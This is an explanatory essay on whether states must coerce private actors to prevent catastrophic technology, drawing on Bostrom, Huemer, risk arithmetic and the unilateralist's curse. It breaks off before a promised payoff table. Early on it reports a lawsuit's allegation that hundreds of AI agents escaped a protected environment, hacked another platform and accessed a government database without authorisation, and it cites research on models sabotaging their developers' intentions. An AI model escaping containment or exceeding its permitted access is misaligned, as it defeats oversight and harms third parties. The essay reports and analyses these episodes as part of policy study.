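# Whether State Coercion Is Needed to Prevent Destructive Private Technology

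## What is being asked, and what counts as coercion?

The debate over state coercion and dangerous technology is about whether governments must be able to force private people and companies to abandon projects that could kill on a vast scale. Few philosophers doubt that a state may use force against murderers and thieves, but it is much less settled whether it may use force against someone who has harmed nobody, may never do so, and is doing work that could prove very useful. Nuclear physics, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) have all raised the question. Some writers think such coercion will become unavoidable as technology grows more powerful. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) presents the best-known version of this view, on which continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance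 become far stronger. Others reply that voluntary restraint, defensive technology or lawsuits can prevent such disasters instead, or that a state strong enough to prevent every disaster would be a greater danger than the technology.

A recent lawsuit raises this question. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued five leading AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX) in the Superior Court in San Francisco. According to Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026), they want a judge to halt the development and deployment of new models until the companies can address risks that the plaintiffs call potentially catastrophic. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that in July hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped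 from a protected environment inside OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked another organisation's platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. They also list other episodes, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

None of these episodes is a catastrophe, and the case for a halt rests on what might come next. Public Citizen, one of the four groups, warns of bioweapons and cyberattacks in its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Some people in the industry fear that AI could cause human extinction. Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic over this concern, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (2026).

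In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic researchers Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models the company had deployed as of summer 2025. They judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a model acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, and contributing substantially to a catastrophe. That estimate covers only released models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their stronger, unreleased models can be safely released.

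One party judges the risk small, another judges it intolerable, and the disaster they disagree about has not happened. May the state still stop the work? Even if it should leave these particular companies alone, must it have the power to stop them?

### How large a harm

A catastrophic risk is a chance of many millions of deaths or comparable lasting damage. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. A pandemic that killed half a billion people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity could recover from it. Bostrom's threshold, "civilizational devastation", lies between the two. It covers any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (some 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He deliberately sets the threshold below extinction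 because he is asking how bad the alternative must be to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic policing, and he thinks the occasional destruction of whole regions would be bad enough.

The distinction between extinction and catastrophic risk matters because the expected losses differ so much. Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, works through an example in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020). If eight billion people at a time live for 80 years each, and the species lasts another million years, about 100 trillion people have yet to live. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century is then an expected loss of 100 million lives, while the same chance of killing ten million people is an expected loss of ten. Huemer says that anyone who accepts this calculation will find grounds for coercion in risks that most people would laugh at. The case for coercion must rest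 on catastrophic risk alone if it is to persuade people who give less weight to those who do not yet exist, or who distrust estimates of one in a million.

### What makes a measure coercive

For most of its history, the word "coercion" meant roughly what states do to people who break the law. Aquinas, Hobbes and Kant all tied it to force and the threat of force, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. In 1969 Robert Nozick proposed a narrower account. Somewhat simplified, one party coerces another when it credibly threatens to make an action less desirable and the other refrains partly for that reason. A failed threat is therefore not coercion, and neither is direct force, because force bypasses the victim's choice. Under this account, a government that frightened a laboratory's owner into closing would be coercing the owner, but one that sent police to carry off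 the equipment would not.

That result is awkward here because it would exclude the strongest things a state can do. Other accounts include them. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen counted detention and the confiscation or destruction of property as coercive acts. Scott Anderson ties coercion to the power some agents have to enforce their decisions about what others will do, by threats or by force. Grant Lamond adds measures that involve no physical contact, such as confiscating a bank account or withdrawing intellectual property rights. His addition is important for companies, which have accounts and patents but cannot be imprisoned.

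Philosophers also dispute whether coercion is wrong by definition. Alan Wertheimer holds that a proposal coerces people when it threatens to leave them worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights, and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. William Edmundson points out that, on this definition, enforcing just laws is not coercive, because the threat of just punishment does not threaten to leave a wrongdoer worse off than he ought to be. Asking whether the state may coerce a dangerous company would then be close to asking whether it may do wrong. It seems better to keep the moral verdict out of the definition. A coercive measure is a state rule or act backed by penalties or force. Licence requirements and air strikes both fit that description, whether or not the state acts rightly in using them.

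Offers fall outside the definition. A state that pays a laboratory to screen its customers is making an offer, while one that fines the laboratory for not screening them is making a threat. The distinction depends on a baseline, meaning how the recipient would have fared without the proposal, and the baseline can be hard to determine. In Nozick's example, a slave owner offers to skip a slave's regular beating in return for some service. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with what anyone owes another human being. A milder version could easily arise if a government that had bought a technology firm's software for years made the next contract conditional on the firm's dropping a project. Whether that counts as pressure or ordinary bargaining depends on whether the firm had any claim to the contract.

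### From disclosure to military force

States can interfere with a dangerous project in many ways, and people who argue for "coercion" often don't say which they mean. Bostrom, for instance, suggests that a few closely monitored providers might synthesise DNA as a service, so that the public could not simply buy synthesis machines. An imaginary firm that sells such machines can illustrate the measures open to a government, from weakest to strongest.

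| Measure | What it would mean for the firm | When the state acts |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | The firm must tell a regulator who buys its machines and what safety tests it has run | Before harm |
| Liability | The firm must compensate the victims if a customer starts an epidemic | After harm |
| Licensing | The firm needs a permit, and may sell only to customers who pass a background check | Before harm |
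| Prohibition | Directors who go on selling face fines or prison | After a forbidden sale, but before any epidemic |
| Seizure | Officials take the machines from the firm and its customers | Before harm |
| Surveillance of the population | The state monitors everybody, since anybody might have kept or built a machine | Before harm |
| Military force | Armed forces destroy a factory abroad that no police can reach | Before harm |

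The order is only approximate. A long prison term for hiding a test result could weigh more heavily on a director than a cheap and quickly granted licence. There is also a large jump from seizure to surveillance, because everything up to seizure burdens the firm and its customers, whereas surveillance burdens people who have never heard of the firm. The injunction that the Californian plaintiffs want belongs with prohibition, because a court would order the companies to stop and could fine or jail those who carried on.

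Liability is the one measure in the table that applies only after harm has occurred, as much of the criminal law does. The great advantage of acting afterwards is that the state need not predict which conduct will be dangerous, and the prospect of paying for the damage still deters most people. Bostrom thinks this is good enough for a problem like greenhouse gas emissions, even if global warming were much worse than it is. Emissions take time to build up, courts can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it is tolerable if a few escape liability. A released pathogen, by contrast, spreads before anyone can sue, even one release may be too many, and the person responsible could never pay for the damage.

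A state that acts beforehand must rely on a forecast, so it will sometimes stop projects that would have done no harm, and it may never learn which ones. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which governments might imprison anyone judged, from some set of unreliable indicators, to have a more than 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. At that threshold there could be about a hundred innocent prisoners for every real plotter. He expects that the public would strongly support such a policy after a few great cities had been destroyed.

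### Necessary, effective, justified

People who argue about this often confuse three claims. The first is that coercion will eventually be necessary, meaning that at some level of technology nothing else could prevent a catastrophe. The second is that coercion would be effective, so a state that tried it would prevent the catastrophe. The third is that coercion is justified, meaning that the state is right to use it. Any of the three can be true while the other two are false.

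Huemer gives the example of a cheap genetic engineering device with which a non-expert could make a virus as transmissible as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS. Suppose that ten million households already own one, that no vaccine could arrive in time, and that a few owners would release a virus no matter what anyone said to them. Anything short of force would fail to prevent disaster, but force would fail too, because the police could never find every device. Coercion is therefore necessary in this case but not sufficient, and a government that ransacked every home would do a great deal of harm without protecting anyone.

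Suppose a single factory makes all the devices, and a cheap air filter stops any virus they can produce. A ban with prison terms would be effective, because it would end production within a week. But with filters in every shop the ban would be pointless, and jailing the factory's managers would be hard to defend.

Finally, suppose that the best available evidence points to grave danger, and the government suspends sales for six months and compensates the makers. Two of them ignore the order. Later tests show that the device cannot make a working virus. The suspension was neither necessary nor effective, yet many people would say that the government was right to impose it, given what it knew. Someone who judges acts only by their results will disagree, and will find it harder to separate justification from necessity and effectiveness.

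Bostrom and Huemer, who make the strongest case for coercion, are more careful than their reputation suggests to separate whether it is necessary from whether it is justified. Bostrom argues that greatly expanded policing and global governance would be necessary in a range of scenarios, and that together they would be enough to stabilise most of them. He doesn't say whether the world should build them, because he hasn't weighed the arguments against them. Huemer's essay has a lurid title, but he mainly defends a claim about necessity. He doubts that restricting a few technologies will be enough, since nobody can foresee every danger, and he doubts that defences will be enough, since destroying things is easier than protecting them. That leaves close monitoring of everyone, government officials above all, and he asks his readers to find a better option. The objection that universal monitoring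 would be horrible doesn't refute his claim that it is necessary, though it may be an excellent argument that it isn't justified.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Robert Hughes that a state may be entitled to make a law without being entitled to enforce it by coercion. He thinks much depends on whether people would comply anyway and on how burdensome enforcement would be. A government might therefore be justified in banning a class of experiments but not in raiding the laboratories of the scientists who perform them.

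### Destroyers, optimists and competitors

A private actor is a person, group or company acting without state authority. Private actors can cause a catastrophe for very different reasons, and a measure that stops one may be useless against another.

Deliberate destroyers want mass destruction, or will cause it even at great personal cost. Bostrom notes that the sect Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Lawsuits and prison terms do not stop such people, so for a destructive enough technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if the police caught every culprit afterwards. The state has to prevent them from getting the means or catch them while they prepare. A destroyer is unlikely to apply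 for a licence, but licensing can still help because it restricts honest firms that would otherwise have sold the equipment.

The mistaken optimist means well but misjudges the danger. The clearest example comes from a government project, the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would take part in the reaction. Both did, the yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A private laboratory could make the same sort of error about a virus. The threat of liability does little to deter an optimist, who does not expect an accident and so does not expect to pay for one. But an optimist will usually listen to evidence and obey an order, so independent testing and a power to suspend the work may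 be enough. The main difficulty is that officials may share the mistake. In Bostrom's purest version of the case, everyone concerned would agree to go ahead, even if they were fully informed of one another's views and free of any rivalry. Coercion protects nobody in that case unless the state judges the risk better than the people it overrules.

A competitor may see the danger but keep going because it expects that stopping alone would only let a rival win. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to find out whether it would. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. AI executives describe a similar problem. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported, and two months later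 employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company may slow down or hold back even when doing so is costly.

A competitor of this kind may welcome coercion, as long as it applies to everyone. Hobbes made the general point in 1651 that whoever keeps an agreement first has no assurance that the others will follow, unless some power can compel them.

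It is not always obvious whether a developer is a mistaken optimist or a competitor in a race. Anthropic is a mistaken optimist if its researchers sincerely believe the risk is low and turn out to be wrong. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public declaration of November 2026, describes it as a competitor, saying that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The Californian plaintiffs make a similar claim about the whole industry. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026), they allege that the companies are knowingly building a technology that poses catastrophic risks. The remedy depends on which description is right. A mistaken optimist needs an inspector with the power to refuse permission, which could work on one company at a time. If the companies are racing, a rule has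 to bind all of them, and an order against the five defendants in San Francisco would not cover developers beyond the court's reach.

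## Why might free access to powerful technology end in disaster unless states use force?

The boldest arguments for coercion assume that some people want mass destruction, and predict that technology will eventually give them the means to kill almost everybody. Evidence may persuade someone who wrongly believes a technology is safe, and a competitor may accept a rule that binds everyone, but neither evidence nor such a rule does much to stop a person who wants mass destruction.

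### Huemer's argument

Huemer is a libertarian, and he offers this as an argument against his own side that he finds hard to answer. He grants that freedom has so far been almost entirely a benefit. Free societies may have more crime, but there was always a limit to what one criminal could do. A lone killer might murder several people, terrorists have killed hundreds and once thousands, and anyone who wanted to kill more than that needed a government. Huemer thinks the limit will not last. His reasoning has six steps:

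1. More advanced technology is more potent, so its users can produce larger effects.
2. It is also more efficient, so the same effect takes less money, time and expertise.
3. It remains open to misuse. The fuel that carries an airliner across an ocean can also bring down a skyscraper.
4. If these trends continue for long enough, a single person will be able to destroy everything, cheaply and easily.
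5. People are so diverse that, among eight billion of them, at least one will think this a good idea.
6. Once the technology in step 4 exists, therefore, somebody will use it unless somebody else can stop them.

Step 5 does not depend on a pessimistic view of human nature. Huemer points out that people evolved to survive and reproduce, yet some kill themselves or choose celibacy. Murders also still happen, although every culture teaches its children not to murder. Instinct and upbringing make destructive acts rare, but they cannot make them rare enough to prevent human extinction if eight billion people each have the power to cause it.

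Step 4 is more doubtful. It extrapolates without giving a date, and it assumes that destructive power will grow faster than everything that might contain it. One of Huemer's readers suggested that humanity might by then have spread over many planets. Huemer replied that we look much closer to world-destroying weapons than to permanent settlements anywhere else. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the weapons will ever be cheap.

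Other readers objected that states are far more dangerous than individuals. Huemer agrees that governments create existential risks, but he thinks the danger depends on how many people can decide alone to cause a disaster. He is almost certain that humanity would be gone within a year if every individual had a device that could destroy it. If only the largest governments had the device, he thinks humanity could expect to last many orders of magnitude longer, because nearly any large group of people wants to go on living. This is a good reason to keep such a device out of private hands, but a much weaker reason to monitor everyone constantly, a conclusion Huemer reaches only by rejecting the alternatives he can think of.

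### The urn of inventions

Bostrom had published a more careful version of the argument the year before. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back once it has been drawn.

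Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Suppose instead that it had needed only a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Szilard might have begged his colleagues not to publish, but he would have persuaded few of them without explaining his reason, and explaining it would have spread the secret. The American government might have closed every physics department, but the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and shot people for hiding it, though broken panes would still have been lying everywhere. Bostrom calls this the optimistic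 scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this example. In its exact form, continued technological development will at some point make devastation "extremely likely" unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which Bostrom thinks describes the present world, has three features:

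- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even when more than 99% of the population strongly disapproves of it.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no dependable way of solving global coordination problems, above all where vital national security interests are at stake.
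- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few are undeterrable destroyers, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom's threshold for devastation is far beyond anything in modern history. His threshold for deaths, 15% of the world's population, is more than double the share that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. His economic threshold is a fall in world GDP of more than half, whereas the Great Depression reduced it by 15% or less.

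Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a world could be vulnerable, and they have very different implications for private actors.

"Easy nukes" is the model for Type 1, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction too easily. What counts as too easy depends on how much damage they can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could make a pathogen in that year that would kill billions with a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

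In Type 2a, powerful actors gain by using a devastating weapon. If nuclear submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, whichever superpower struck first might have escaped retaliation, so each would have had reason to strike quickly. In Type 2b, a great many people each do a little damage because they gain from it, as with greenhouse gas emissions. Bostrom suspects that a private gain of less than 1% of annual income might tempt half the world's population to do this. Type 0 is a case of bad luck, in which even well-coordinated people would go ahead with a technology and discover too late that it was fatal.

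The hypothesis could therefore be true without supporting much coercion of private actors. If the only technology that could destroy civilization were a Type 2a weapon that only states could build, policing citizens more closely would not help, and Bostrom suspects it might make matters worse. The argument for using force against private persons rests mostly on Type 1 and partly on the other types.

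Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether stronger policing would do more good than harm, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis would be hard to refute by experience, because its only timeframe is "at some point" and a peaceful century would not disprove it.

### How many attempts could get through?

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the number of people who have the means. Suppose that N people can each cause a catastrophe, and that each of them has a probability q of doing so in any one year. If they all act independently, the chance that nobody does so in T years is

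(1 − q)^(NT)

When q is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product q × N × T, which is the expected number of attempts. The physician John Sotos used the same formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to estimate how long technical civilisations last, and calculated that their median survival time is roughly 0.7 divided by q × N.

If 1,000 specialists each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a century would be a little under 10%. Sotos gets the same annual risk from 10,000 people who each have a one-in-ten-million chance, and he thinks a few new biotechnologies could soon give that many people the means. Between 2008 and 2015, about 180,000 author names each appeared on at least five papers about genetic techniques, although far fewer of those people were engineering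 organisms.

Now suppose that all eight billion people have the means, and that each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using them. There would be about eight attempts a year on average, and the chance of a year without any would be about one in 3,000. One in a billion is not an especially pessimistic figure, since Bostrom's 8,000 undeterrable people would also make eight attempts a year if each had only a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of acting.

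At that rate there would be 800 attempts in a century. If a single success would be a catastrophe, the police would have to stop nearly all of them.

| Share of attempts stopped | Expected successes in a century | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8 | 99.97% |
| 99.9% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 99.99% | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 99.999% | 0.008 | 0.8% |

To bring the risk down to about 1% a century, the police could miss only one attempt in 80,000.

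Deterrence cannot prevent every attack. If the threat of prison dissuaded 99 of every 100 would-be attackers, the rest would still make eight attempts in a century, and they would be the people who care least about prison. Bostrom also doubts that making people less destructive would help much. Nobody knows how many undeterrable people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. It might take one or thousands. Halving their number helps only if the threshold lies between the old number and the new one, which is a narrow range if the threshold is about equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude. He estimates that halving the group would remove only 5% or 10% of the risk.

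But coercion may fail too, so someone who accepts the pessimistic premises can't simply conclude that a stronger state would prevent disaster. Bostrom observes that murders still happen even in highly functional states, which try hard to prevent them. The kind of universal monitoring Huemer considers would have to succeed 99.999% of the time, in every country, for a hundred years.

With the 1,000 specialists, the police would have a far easier job, because stopping nine attempts in ten would reduce the risk to 1% a century. The state can also limit N, the number of people who hold the means. If q is one in a billion, about 100,000 people could hold the means for a century before the risk reached 1%. Keeping a capability scarce therefore takes much less force than catching everyone who misuses it once it is everywhere. Sotos notes that nuclear weapon designs are comparatively well known, yet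 he estimates that only about two people could end civilisation with them, the leaders of the United States and Russia, because he counts only those who have both the weapons and the means of delivering them. Enriched uranium is a chokepoint, a scarce input that lets states control a technology without watching everyone. The world of "easy nukes" is frightening because it has no such chokepoint.

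The assumption that the few who keep access would be as safe as everybody else may be wrong. Sotos's version of q covers incompetence and faulty safeguards as well as malice, and people who handle dangerous material every day have more chances to make a fatal mistake.

### Is destruction getting easier?

Huemer's step 4 and Bostrom's Type 1 both require individuals to gain destructive power. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that this is happening. In a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to, whether with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claims that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of the lethality of weapons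 through history. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

This is good evidence against a steady rise, but weaker evidence against a sudden jump, the kind a black ball would cause. In the "easy nukes" scenario, the same series would have looked flat until the week of Szilard's discovery.

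Many people expect the jump in destructive power to come from biology, because a pathogen copies itself and the harm need not grow with the attacker's budget. Two experiments have tested whether AI makes this more likely. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Without a teacher or a protocol, the participants had to work out tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off, and the others had only the ordinary internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Its members were 1.4 times as likely to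 succeed on a typical task, according to a pooled estimate, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

Results were very different when the work was all on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. Experts using only the internet had also been tested on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting hazardous information despite the models' safeguards.

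So, at least in mid-2025, AI had made knowledge much easier to obtain, but practical skill was still an obstacle. Newer models may help more than those tested in the laboratory trial. The trial's low success rate is also only partly reassuring, because nine of 153 beginners finished the core steps in a single summer. However, the participants were given a stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would first have to find. This suggests that controlling equipment and materials may still be a way to stop attackers after the knowledge has spread.

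### Are the willing also able?

The arithmetic for eight billion people assumes that everyone has the means. But an attacker must be both willing and able, and the two may rarely go together. A person who can engineer a virus has usually trained for years, and has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice strange behaviour. If the combination is rare enough, there can be many capable people and very few attempts.

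Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that AI will weaken this protection. In passages quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he describes most individual attackers as disturbed and unpredictable, and argues that the unskilled ones stand to gain most from AI that makes mass killing easier. Unlike Huemer, he would bet against attacks coming as soon as they become widely possible, but he worries about the cumulative risk across millions of people and several years. Sotos also mentions the person who studies a technology specifically to end civilisation, for whom q is therefore close to one.

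The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom says little about who the undeterrable are. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he argues that they are not a fixed group and that we should ask what makes someone undeterrable. His own answer is totalitarianism. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, oppressive surveillance would create some of the attackers it was meant to catch. A novel is thin evidence for that, and the effect would probably matter less if surveillance stopped nearly every attempt. If it intercepted 99.999% of attempts, doubling their number would raise the risk over a century from 0.8% to 1.6%. If it intercepted 99.9%, the risk would rise from 55% to 80%.

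### Are the attempts independent?

The formula assumes that people decide independently of one another and that q stays constant for a century, neither of which is realistic. Bostrom expects imitation, because one attack would show everybody that such attacks are possible. On the other hand, a failed attempt might frighten governments into closing off the technology. Deadly attacks would also reduce the number of potential attackers. Sotos describes a 2013 model by Cooper in which each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills half the population. Taken literally, that means about a thousand attacks in the first year, yet humanity lasts 8,000 years on average before extinction, only because the attacks kill most of the potential attackers. Even so, devastation in Bostrom's sense would come almost at once in this model.

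The calculation also depends on q, which nobody knows. Suppose q is equally likely to be two in a billion or practically zero, perhaps because the method everyone has learned does not work. The expected number of successful attacks is still eight a year, but the chance of surviving the century rises from practically nil to about one half. Sotos argues that variation in q around its average can only shorten a civilisation's life, which is correct if some people are more dangerous than others but wrong if the uncertainty concerns everybody at once. Even odds of survival would still be appalling, but they are much better than Huemer's near-certainty of extinction within a year.

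Dependence between plots can also work against the police. If new plots all fall in the same police blind spot, a record of stopping 99.999% of earlier plots offers little protection.

### Must defence lose?

Huemer uses a Cold War example to show why defence loses. When the Soviet Union was considering a missile defence system, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told its leaders that the United States would respond by building more missiles, because missiles were cheaper than a system that could destroy them. The Soviets dropped the idea. But McNamara had a superpower's budget, and a lone attacker can't respond to every new vaccine or air filter by expanding an arsenal.

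Sotos has better reasons for expecting defence to lag behind in biology. There may be many possible attacks, each needing its own remedy. Somebody must detect the outbreak and identify the agent, and health services must test, manufacture and deliver the remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the infection takes hold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, since the threat of retaliation does little to deter a suicide terrorist.

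Defences may not have to meet that very demanding standard alone. If the police stop 99% of attempts and defences independently defeat 99.9% of the rest, together they stop 99.999%.

### Can anyone see the black ball coming?

Hanson also worries more generally that extreme scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Some very unlikely disasters would call for much more government and others for much less, and it is hard to weigh them against each other. He adds that existing institutions seem to handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites the policy world's response to early fears about nanotechnology. He would rather improve governance in general than build it around the worst case.

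The complaint would be much weaker if someone could tell in advance which technologies were dangerous. Ćirković thinks this is possible. He finds the urn misleading because it makes invention look random, whereas real technologies develop from one another. A car owner may not know which of tens of thousands of parts has failed, but a good mechanic has a rough map of what each group of parts does. Ćirković wants researchers to draw a similar map of technologies, including ones not yet built, so that governments could avoid the black balls and leave the rest alone. Bostrom concedes part of this by allowing that the balls might have textures that give some clue to their colour.

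Even a partial map of the dangers would help, because it would let governments restrict a few technologies instead of watching everybody. Huemer doubts that anyone could foresee all the dangers. Ćirković replies, not very persuasively, that Auguste Comte thought we would never learn what distant stars are made of, and that Orville Wright said no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. These examples show that confident pessimists are often wrong, but also that a leading expert can fail to foresee the next step in his own field.

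Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase a risk by producing information that helps someone cause harm. A detailed guide to catastrophic technologies would help people who want to cause destruction find the means to do it, so the researchers who wrote it would have to decide how much to publish.

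## Why might well-meaning scientists and companies fail to stop on their own?

Well-meaning people can cause a disaster when any one of them can go ahead with a project alone. The most optimistic one then decides for all, so harmful projects go ahead too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their introductory example, a team working on an HIV vaccine accidentally creates a strain of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help other scientists prepare a defence, but it could also help somebody build a weapon. Most of the team think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the strain at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

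### The most optimistic actor decides

The curse is a matter of statistics. Suppose N actors each estimate the value of a project to the world, each with an independent error, and each goes ahead only if the estimate is positive. If the project is in fact harmful, let p be the chance that a single actor mistakes it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

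Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor wrongly goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 58% with five actors and about 97% with twenty, even though no actor is more reckless in the larger group. The outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to get further from the truth as the group grows, while the average of all the estimates tends to get closer.

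Bostrom and colleagues stress that the actors in this model are neither selfish nor biased. One of their historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, thinking that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

It is just as easy to think of lone actors who did good, and an essay called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends them. Bostrom and colleagues themselves cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past were often too deferential, so the curse may have offset an opposite bias.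 If the stakes are catastrophic, I would add that many good surprises can make up for a few bad ones only if none of the bad ones is ruinous.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A chemist who sends a doubtful malaria drug on for testing does little damage, because later trials will look for side effects. Markets rely on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for small chances of enormous harm, in poorly regulated fields, and with new technologies. A technology that could cause a catastrophe may well meet all three conditions.

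### Which remedies work without enforcement?

One remedy is for the actors to share their data and reasoning voluntarily. This may be impossible if they don't know who the others are, or unwise if the data are dangerous. People also often still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

Actors can correct for the curse without communicating. Each actor's decision matters only if all the others hold back, and if they do, they have probably seen something it missed. Each should therefore require more than a barely positive estimate before going ahead. In one version of the model, each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above 1. For a project whose true value is −1, this reduces the chance that any of them goes ahead from about 50% to about 9%. But everyone has to apply the correction and know roughly how many others there are.

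Even scientists who reason perfectly would often make the wrong decision. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* gives a formula for researchers who must each decide whether to write a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Suppose there are 15 researchers, each of whom judges correctly 75% of the time. If they simply follow their own judgement, a harmful paper gets written 99% of the time. If they all allow for the unilateralist's curse, each researcher who thinks the paper is beneficial writes it only about 15% of the time. The chance that a harmful paper gets written then falls to about 43%, but a beneficial paper goes unwritten about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, whether the paper was harmful or beneficial.

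In the example with five actors, voting also cuts the chance of a mistake, from 58% to 3%. But the losers have to accept the result. If one of the five ignores the vote, the chance rises to about 17%. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a nation that wants to vote on a plan to cool the Earth while intending to go ahead whatever the others decide. Deferring to national law has a similar weakness, because the most permissive country then plays the role of the most optimistic actor.

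Limiting the vote to actors with the means to carry out a project will favour enthusiasts, because those who thought it harmful may never have acquired the means. Millions of people excluded from the vote may have to live with the result.

One of the philosophers' less serious suggestions is to let the tallest actor decide. With five actors, this would reduce the chance of a mistake from 58% to 16%, because the group would make one decision instead of five. A regulator could therefore help even if its judgement were no better than the scientists', provided that the scientists disagreed with one another and everyone obeyed the regulator. Having too many regulators, however, would make wrongful vetoes more likely. If five agencies could each veto a project whose true value was +1, at least one would wrongly do so 58% of the time.

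### Two companies in a race

Scientists under the curse share a goal but disagree about how to reach it, whereas companies may agree completely about the danger and still go ahead because each wants to beat the other. Suppose two companies are developing a risky technology, and each must choose whether to stop. The table shows the payoff to one company, and the other faces the same choice.

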